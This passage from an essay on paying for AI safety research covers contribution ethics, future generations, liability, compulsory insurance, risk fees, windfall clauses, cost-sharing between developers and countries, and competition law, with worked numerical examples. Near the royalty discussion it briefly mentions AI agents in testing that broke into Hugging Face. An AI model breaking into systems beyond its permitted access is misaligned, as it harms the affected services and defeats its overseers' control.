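Julia Nefsky is also sceptical of the appeal to averages. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a post, reports her view that people in these cases have either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny one. In a 2017 article she proposed that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it. The act must be able to play a part in causing the result, and when the person acts, it must still be possible that the result will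 not come about, partly because too few people act that way. Someone who adds a pint when the water cart might still set off half empty is helping, even if others would have filled it anyway, but she is not helping if the cart is already full.

Nefsky's account explains why it is reasonable to join in before the outcome is certain. But it does not specify how strong the reason to help is, so we cannot use it to decide whether helping is worth 10 dollars or a year's work.

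Katz makes the related claim that a customer who buys from a company that does wrong helps cause the wrong, even if it would have happened without her purchase. If that is correct, people who pay for a careless developer's chatbot cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that the developer has millions of other customers.

### Money, careers and votes

Kagan's reasoning applies best to gifts of money, because a laboratory can keep a surplus and put it towards its next researcher. Richard's paper shirts, by contrast, fall apart after a month, so an unsold one achieves nothing. The main exception is a laboratory whose large funder has promised to cover any shortfall. A gift of 100 dollars then saves that funder 100 dollars, and its effect depends on what the funder does with the money.

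A researcher considering a move into AI safety would make a noticeable contribution, but how much she adds depends on who would do the job if she didn't. Suppose she would produce ten useful results and the next candidate eight. By taking the job she adds two results, plus whatever the other candidate does instead. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she adds all ten. This comparison can give her a good reason to move, but not a duty, because a change of career is rarely a modest sacrifice and no fair scheme has assigned her the work.

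Budolfson's objection matters most for votes, because a vote has a deadline and surplus votes do not carry over. Suppose a proposal on AI safety would be worth 100 million dollars to society, and a million other people are voting on it. If polls suggest that any number of yes votes from 480,000 to 560,000 is equally likely, there is about one chance in 80,000 that the others will split evenly and one more yes vote will decide the result. That extra vote is worth 1,250 dollars to society on average. If polls reliably put the number between 520,000 and 600,000, the extra vote is worth practically nothing.

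Nefsky's account gives a similar answer in this example. In the close contest, a supporter who votes helps the proposal pass, even if it eventually wins by 30,000 votes. In the safe contest, the proposal could hardly fail for lack of votes, so she has little reason to vote to help it pass.

### People who are not yet born

If AI killed everyone, there would be no later generations. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in risks to humanity's entire future has enormous expected value. Reducing these risks is a public good shared across generations, because nobody can exclude people born later from the benefit. The living receive only part of that benefit, so even a world government would do too little if it considered only its present citizens.

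The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, adds that small yearly probabilities accumulate. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, comes to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

We can't owe future people protection as a matter of fair play, because they have done nothing for us, but we might owe it as a duty of aid. Counting them would make it much easier for safety research to match bed nets. Suppose 100 trillion more people will live if humanity survives. A billion dollars of safety research would then match the nets if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 500 million, compared with one in 40,000 when only living people count. A reduction that small is even harder to measure, so a funder would have still less protection against exaggerated claims.

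Many people also deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Those 100 trillion people will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen, so if it does, nobody will have been deprived of a life they should have had. Rethink Priorities finds that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even in some cases where protecting future people has the higher expected value.

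These objections are much weaker for disasters that humanity survives. If AI helped establish a dictatorship that lasted for centuries, the people living under it would exist and could fairly complain that their ancestors had failed to take cheap precautions. Some future people can even help pay for those precautions, because a government can borrow for research now and leave later taxpayers to repay part of the debt.

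## Ways to pay for safety research and divide the cost

A government can borrow to pay for safety research, but it still has to decide how to spend the money and who will repay it. It can also make developers pay, through liability, compulsory insurance or fees. Each method corrects a different cause of the shortfall in safety, so one that works well against free riding may do nothing about racing between developers.

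| Method | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Spillovers from research | May pay for work that would have happened anyway |
| Joint industry fund | Free riding between developers | Leaves out harm to bystanders |
| Liability | Harm to outsiders | A company can't pay more than it has |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm to outsiders, and free riding on research | Insurers struggle with dangers nobody has foreseen |
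| Fee on added risk | Harm from faster development | Somebody has to estimate the risk |
| Sharing the winner's prize | Racing | Raises no money until somebody wins |

### Grants and joint funds

Much of the benefit of published safety research goes to people who did not pay for it. A grant lets taxpayers cover the part of the cost that a researcher or company can't recover. If a project costs 30 million dollars and would save a developer 12 million, a grant of slightly more than 18 million is enough to make the project worthwhile for the developer. But the developer knows better than the government what it would save, and has a reason to understate the figure to get a larger grant.

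Some applicants would do the work without a grant. Suppose a government pays 1 million dollars for each of ten projects, four of which would have gone ahead anyway. Its 10 million buys six extra projects, at about 1.7 million each. That may still be a bargain, but a funder who thinks an extra project costs only 1 million will approve too many.

Governments should normally require publication of the safety research they fund, because if a method stays secret, taxpayers have paid for a club good that its owner can withhold from others. Even well-designed grants do not slow the race among developers, because a developer that accepts one still gains as much as before from releasing its systems early.

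A joint industry fund can stop developers from waiting for one another to pay. The leading developers already have a small one. A larger fund would have to settle how much each member pays. Suppose a project costs 30 million and three developers would gain 20, 10 and 6 million from it. If each pays 10 million, the third loses 4 million and will refuse. If they pay in proportion to their gains, they contribute about 16.7, 8.3 and 5 million, and all three gain more than they pay. Each would then want to understate its gain, so the fund may do better to base its charges on something visible, such as computing power.

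No formula of this kind takes bystanders into account, so the developers would still pay no more than their own gain of 36 million. Raising more would require either public money or a law that makes developers pay for the harm they do.

### Liability and what a company can pay

A developer that must compensate everyone it harms has a reason to prevent the harm, but only up to the amount it can pay. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if a court could award its victims more than the company has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in the 1980s.

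Suppose an AI accident would cost outsiders 100 billion dollars, and the developer can lower the chance of one from 2 to 1 per cent a year by spending 600 million a year on containment. The spending is worthwhile for society, since it prevents an expected loss of 1 billion a year. Whether it is worthwhile for the developer depends on the developer's wealth and on the law. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so containment protects it from the whole claim. The table shows how much containment saves the developer each year.

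| The most the developer can pay (billions of dollars) | Saving under strict liability (millions) | Saving under negligence (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 400 |
| 40 | 400 | 800 |
| 80 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 100 or more | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The developer pays for containment only if doing so saves it more than 600 million. For that to happen, it must be able to pay at least 60 billion in damages under strict liability, but 30 billion is enough under negligence.

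The negligence rule works this well only if courts know how much care to demand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that in practice courts compare a company with the rest of its industry. If no developer spends 600 million on containment, a court may find that none of them was negligent. A careful developer would also owe nothing for accidents that still happen, so it might run more dangerous systems than if it had to pay for those accidents. For these reasons, Trout prefers strict liability for catastrophic accidents.

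Trout also asks which companies could survive a bill of 20 billion dollars, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral, with yearly revenue of about 30 million dollars, and Cohere, with about 100 million, could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at 300 billion dollars although it was losing billions a year. It would probably have had to raise the money from those investors, who might have pulled out instead.

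The leading companies have grown a great deal since then. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion dollars. A bill for 20 billion dollars looks much less threatening to a company of that size. But a valuation depends on expected profits, and a disaster big enough to produce a huge claim could also wipe those out. Much of an AI company's value also lies in its algorithms and its staff, who can leave.

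Trout was surprised to conclude that the ability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies each had to keep 20 billion dollars in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but it fits the race models, in which a developer that pays for all the harm it causes may still rush for fear of losing to a rival.

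Tan argues that liability can deter developers from risking extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue. Tan's reason is that the same flaw may cause either a survivable disaster or extinction, and the developer can't tell beforehand which it will get. Suppose nine in ten failures would cost $50 billion and the tenth would kill everyone. A precaution that halves the chance of any failure also halves the chance of extinction, even if the developer takes it only to avoid paying the $50 billion. Liability doesn't encourage precautions that work only against extinction, so the case for public money is stronger there.

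### Insurance as a shared research fund

An insurer adds its own money to what victims can collect, which gives it a reason to make accidents rarer. It can inspect its customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for research. But an insured company may take less care because somebody else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance makes the public safer depends on which effect is stronger.

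Insurers currently have little reason to study AI catastrophes, because they don't cover them. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout on any one claim.

Compulsory insurance could give an insurer a reason to fund research that developers won't. In the earlier example, three developers refused to fund a research project because it cost 60 million dollars and would save them only 36 million, although bystanders would gain 100 million. If the developers were liable for the bystanders' losses and one insurer covered all three, the project would save that insurer 100 million in claims, so it would pay the 60 million. If three insurers each covered one developer, each would save only about 33 million, and none would fund the project alone.

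Competition also discourages insurers from paying to make customers safer, because a rival can then offer those customers a lower price. Trout cites evidence, including research on Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. He therefore wants a law that would probably lead to a single specialised insurer. In effect, the law would make developers join a shared research fund.

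| | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | The few developers of the most capable models |
| Against what | A wide range of harms, most of them small | Named catastrophic risks |
| Least cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Outside insurers with a high financial rating |

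The last row matters because a developer that insures itself through a subsidiary has only moved money within its own corporate group, so no outsider has examined the risk or has anything to lose.

Insurers told Trout that a few might offer cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered. He expects them to refuse to cover far more than $500 million. A government that required $2 billion of cover would therefore have to help create an insurer. Trout suggests encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry provide joint cover at a higher price if the developers don't form one.

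American nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the plants' owners realised that one careless company could ruin them all. They set up a mutual insurer and an institute to inspect plants. The insurer covers only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful example of an industry regulating itself, but it also depended on the government. In one case the institute passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, and two of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

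The owners had liability insurance before the accident too, from an investor-owned company. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better. One accident is weak evidence for that, but he also reports that most known cases of insurers succeeding as private regulators involve mutuals.

An insurer would fund only some kinds of safety research. Trout expects it to support work that makes its customers' current products less dangerous, such as controlling untrustworthy agents or testing for dangerous capabilities. It would have no reason to pay for an entirely new way of building AI, so grants would still have to cover that. The insurer would also ignore harm that never leads to a claim. If the schoolteacher can't find out which generator produced a picture of her, she can't sue its developer, so the insurer saves no money by preventing similar pictures.

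Trout finds that insurers price a new risk fairly well once they know it exists, even if they are unsure of its size. But they did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long business closures during Covid-19, and both caused ruinous losses. A developer's first serious accident may surprise them in the same way. Trout replies that governments did not foresee those events either, and he proposes that the law require insurers to search for new threats. His employer could gain from such a law, although it did not fund his paper.

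### Fees on added risk

A fee can make developers pay for the risks they create before anyone is hurt, but it has to vary with the risk to encourage safety. The US oil spill fund relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel. The money helps victims, but a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one, so the tax gives neither a reason to improve. Trout suggests that a government could instead act as the insurer of last resort for disasters too large for private insurers to cover, charge each developer according to its risk, and spend the proceeds on safety.

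*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a fee that developers would pay voluntarily. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing an activity by the harm it does to others. A regulator would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data and some discoveries. Each deal would make both developers more valuable, but it would also bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety research. The regulator would charge a fee equal to the expected damage the deal adds and spend it on alignment research.

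Suppose a deal between two developers would make each worth 5 billion dollars more but bring AGI forward by two months. Each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that costs 1 trillion dollars. A fee equal to the expected harm is therefore 0.2 per cent of 1 trillion, or 2 billion. The developers pay it and keep 8 billion of their combined gain. If the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion, the fee is 20 billion, and they rightly drop the deal because it would gain them only 10 billion.

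Developers will use the regulator only if they can't make the same deal more cheaply themselves. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are expensive, because rivals have to find assets that fit together, agree on who owns the results and check that nobody cheats. Developers who had met through the regulator might later bypass it, but it could threaten to shut them out of future deals. That threat works while they expect many more deals, so it would be weakest just before one of them reached AGI, when a shortcut could do the most damage.

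The fee does not protect anyone by itself. In the example, bystanders are better off only if 2 billion dollars of research reduces their expected losses by more than the deal raises them. Otherwise, they would have been safer without the regulator, since Kapelko assumes that developers would rarely have made the deal on their own. Kapelko's formula also counts only a single developer's loss from a catastrophe. A fee that included everyone else's loss would be far higher and would probably stop most deals.

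Some of the research might also make AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too large a share of the money has this effect, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. Even a smaller share becomes a problem as the scheme grows. Suppose safety research would reach the necessary level in eight years, and the leading developer would be ready to deploy AGI in 12. With four times as many deals, the eight years fall to four. But if research that leaked from the safety programme drives nearly all progress in capability, the 12 years fall to three, and the developer is ready to deploy AGI a year before safety research reaches the necessary level.

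Kapelko's answer is to fund only projects that have a low correlation with capability on the measure from *Safetywashing*. That measure is a poor guide to how one project will affect the next model, so it is a weak safeguard for a scheme that depends on it so heavily.

### Sharing the winner's prize

Developers race partly because the winner may take nearly everything, and a windfall clause would commit the winner to donating much of any enormous profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* calculates the effect in the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize, and developers value each donated dollar at *w* dollars, enmity shrinks to

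*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* + *tw*)

In a hypothetical case with two developers, the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 1, and both value a donated dollar at 60 cents.

| Share of the prize pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader gives away most of its prize and still more than doubles its expected payoff, because without the clause there is a 70 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. A leader with a lead of 0.9 has less to gain because it would already choose a safety level of 0.9. An 80 per cent pledge would cut its payoff from 0.9 to 0.68, but a pledge of about 16 per cent would be enough to make it completely safe and would raise its payoff to 0.94.

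The paper finds that in a wide range of cases developers would gain from joining, especially when the race is most dangerous. They would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The clause can be written to take effect only once every developer has signed, so that they don't wait for each other to sign first.

The choice of causes matters too. If developers care nothing for the causes, *w* is 0, and enmity and danger stay the same. The same is true if the winner can pick causes that only it cares about, since its rival still gets nothing. The winner might also refuse to pay. The paper acknowledges that a company that controlled AI this powerful might be able to obstruct the courts.

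Tan recommends combining prize-sharing with liability, since liability makes unsafe deployment more expensive and sharing reduces the reward for being first. Tan also finds that verification slows the race at first but makes its last stage unstable, when a player close to success may break away. Sharing would make the prize smaller, giving that player less reason to do so.

A windfall clause raises no money for research until a company makes enormous profits. Chan and colleagues point out that a royalty on the revenue from AI models could start at once. They want their public data trust to negotiate one, mainly to support artists and others whose work AI uses or replaces, but a government could also use a royalty to fund safety research. A royalty of 1 per cent on annual sales of 50 billion dollars would raise 500 million dollars a year. But sales are a poor measure of danger. The agents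 that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so OpenAI would have paid no royalty for running them.

### Dividing a budget of 100

Suppose an international safety programme costs 100 million dollars a year and has four possible contributors: a large developer, a small developer, a rich country and a poor country that builds no advanced AI. They could divide the cost by how much each adds to the risk, how much each can afford or how much each gains.

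- **Risk.** The large developer creates 60 per cent of the danger, the small one 30 per cent and the rich country's military 10 per cent.
- **Money to spare.** The large developer has 20 billion dollars a year, the small one nothing, the rich country 900 billion and the poor country 80 billion.
- **Benefit.** The programme would save the developers 150 million and 50 million a year in accidents. The rich country has 100 million people, who would each pay 10 dollars for the protection. The poor country has 300 million, who can each afford to pay 1 dollar.

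| Share of the cost (millions of dollars) | By contribution to the risk | By ability to pay | By benefit, at what people would pay | By benefit, at 10 dollars for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | 60 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Small developer | 30 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Rich country | 10 | 90 | 67 | 24 |
| Poor country | 0 | 8 | 20 | 71 |

The large developer's share ranges from 2 to 60 million and the poor country's from nothing to 71 million. The most surprising result is in the last column, where valuing everyone's safety equally leaves the poor country with most of the bill because more people live there. Equal value seems the fairest way to measure benefit and is a good reason to protect people, but it doesn't justify charging them this way.

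Benefit works better as a ceiling, so that nobody has to pay more than the programme is worth to them. In this example, neither of the first two principles would charge anyone more than that. Those two principles conflict most sharply over the small developer, which creates 30 per cent of the danger and has no money. Poverty is a much better excuse for a poor country than for a company, because a country can't choose to be rich, but a company that can't pay for the danger it creates can stop creating it.

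One reasonable compromise is to split the budget by type of work and use a different rule to share the cost of each part. Suppose 60 million goes to making the contributors' own systems safe and 40 million to basic research and to models whose developers no longer exist. If the contributors split the 60 million by how much each adds to the risk and the 40 million by ability to pay, the large developer pays about 37 million, the small one 18 million, the rich country 42 million and the poor country 3 million.

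A party that pays for research may pass some of the cost on to others. Suppose the large developer pays 60 million and recovers half of it through higher prices, and a fifth of its customers live in the poor country. Those customers then pay 6 million, even though their country was supposed to pay nothing. A government that wants to protect them has to look at prices as well as contributions.

The climate principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" includes every country but asks more of some than others. The case for differentiation rested partly on history. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the rich countries of the global North have used more than three times their share of what the atmosphere can safely absorb. This precedent supports unequal shares for AI safety, but it can't be used to calculate them. Countries can measure emissions in tonnes, but there is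 no agreed unit for the danger from an AI system. Computing power is a possible substitute, but a carefully contained system and a careless one would count the same if they used equal amounts.

### Countries that build no frontier AI

Critics of global public goods argue that the phrase "shared responsibility" can hide how little power most countries have. Blomquist and colleagues describe the work of researchers who see apparently neutral rules in climate agreements as a way for powerful states to control weaker ones. For example, powerful states negotiating the Paris Agreement pushed for fewer binding duties and weaker transparency measures, which mattered most to small countries in immediate danger.

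AI safety could repeat this pattern because so few countries build the most capable systems. Other countries could have to follow rules written elsewhere about dangers they did not create. Some fear the rules will also slow their access to useful AI. Supporters of strict rules may answer that safe AI will eventually make everyone richer. Blomquist and colleagues reply that governments of poorer countries can't ignore present inequality for the sake of that promise, since they could miss both the early benefits and the decisions that shape the later ones.

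A rule can be unfair even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a start-up in the poor country adapts an existing model to advise farmers, and earns 200,000 dollars a year. A compulsory safety test that costs 500,000 dollars would put it out of business, although its product adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe. The original developer would hardly notice the expense. It would be fairer to test the original model thoroughly and ask the start-up to check only what it has changed.

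Voting rights need to be settled separately from contributions. If votes were proportional to contributions, a country that paid 90 per cent of the budget would control the programme, and a poor country excused from paying would have no vote. The programme could instead give every country a say in which dangers to study, and pay for training so that poorer countries have experts to send.

The criticism justifies asking some countries for little or no money, but it does not justify exempting any country from rules on building dangerous systems. Developers could move to an exempt country to escape the rules, and its own people would be among those at risk.

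### Would compulsory sharing discourage research?

Compulsory sharing might discourage companies from doing safety research, as Blomquist and colleagues fear. Suppose a method costs a company 15 million dollars to develop. It would bring in 20 million if the company kept it secret, but only 8 million if rivals had it too. A law requiring immediate publication would turn a profit of 5 million into a loss of 7 million, so the company would not do the research and nobody would get the method.

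A government can avoid this by paying. If the law requires publication, a grant of slightly more than 7 million makes the project worthwhile again. If publication is voluntary, the government has to offer more than 12 million, the value of keeping the method secret. Compulsory sharing with a grant is cheaper for taxpayers, but it works only if officials can identify promising projects in advance. Buying finished methods costs more but avoids paying for failures.

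The worry matters much less for work on rare catastrophes, because a developer loses little by having to publish a method that customers would not reward anyway. A law could therefore require developers to share urgent findings about catastrophic dangers but not ordinary product improvements.

### Incumbents and competition law

Rules with high fixed costs favour large companies. If 2 billion dollars of insurance cover costs 10 per cent a year, a developer would pay 200 million dollars annually. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer with sales of 50 billion, but twice the revenue of a company the size of Cohere in 2025. Large companies could gain even more if the law let them insure themselves. Trout expects that smaller companies would then be unable to find cover at all, which is another reason he would forbid self-insurance.

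Trout would apply the law only to the few developers of the most capable models, and suggests that any smaller developers it covers could buy less insurance if they do less. The amount should depend on how dangerous a company's models are, not on its sales, because a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. Some small companies would then have to leave the field, which would reduce competition and may raise prices for customers. But a company that can't afford this insurance was competing partly by leaving the public to bear the risk of its product.

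Cooperation on safety can conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on prices or to hold back products together. Three developers that agree to delay their next models for six months may be protecting the public, but they are also restricting supply, and a court might find it hard to tell their agreement from collusion. Banning all contact between developers would also be dangerous. If five developers each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a harmful release is safe, and they judge independently, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. Trout calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", and it arises even if every developer means well. Sharing test results could reveal some of these mistakes before a release.

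The law can separate the two kinds of cooperation fairly well. Companies can publish joint research, share warnings and use common tests without discussing prices or customers. If they need to exchange secrets, an independent body can collect the information and pass on only what is relevant to safety. Trout argues that compulsory insurance would also help, because developers would be cooperating through a government-approved institution. Kapelko's matchmaker would have more difficulty, because its deals help rivals build better products together, not just safer ones.

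Delays are the hardest case. If companies privately agree to slow down, the public has to trust companies that might profit from the agreement, and any of them can leave it. If a legislature or regulator sets the limit instead, developers don't need to agree among themselves, and officials can hear from customers and bystanders before deciding how long the delay should last.
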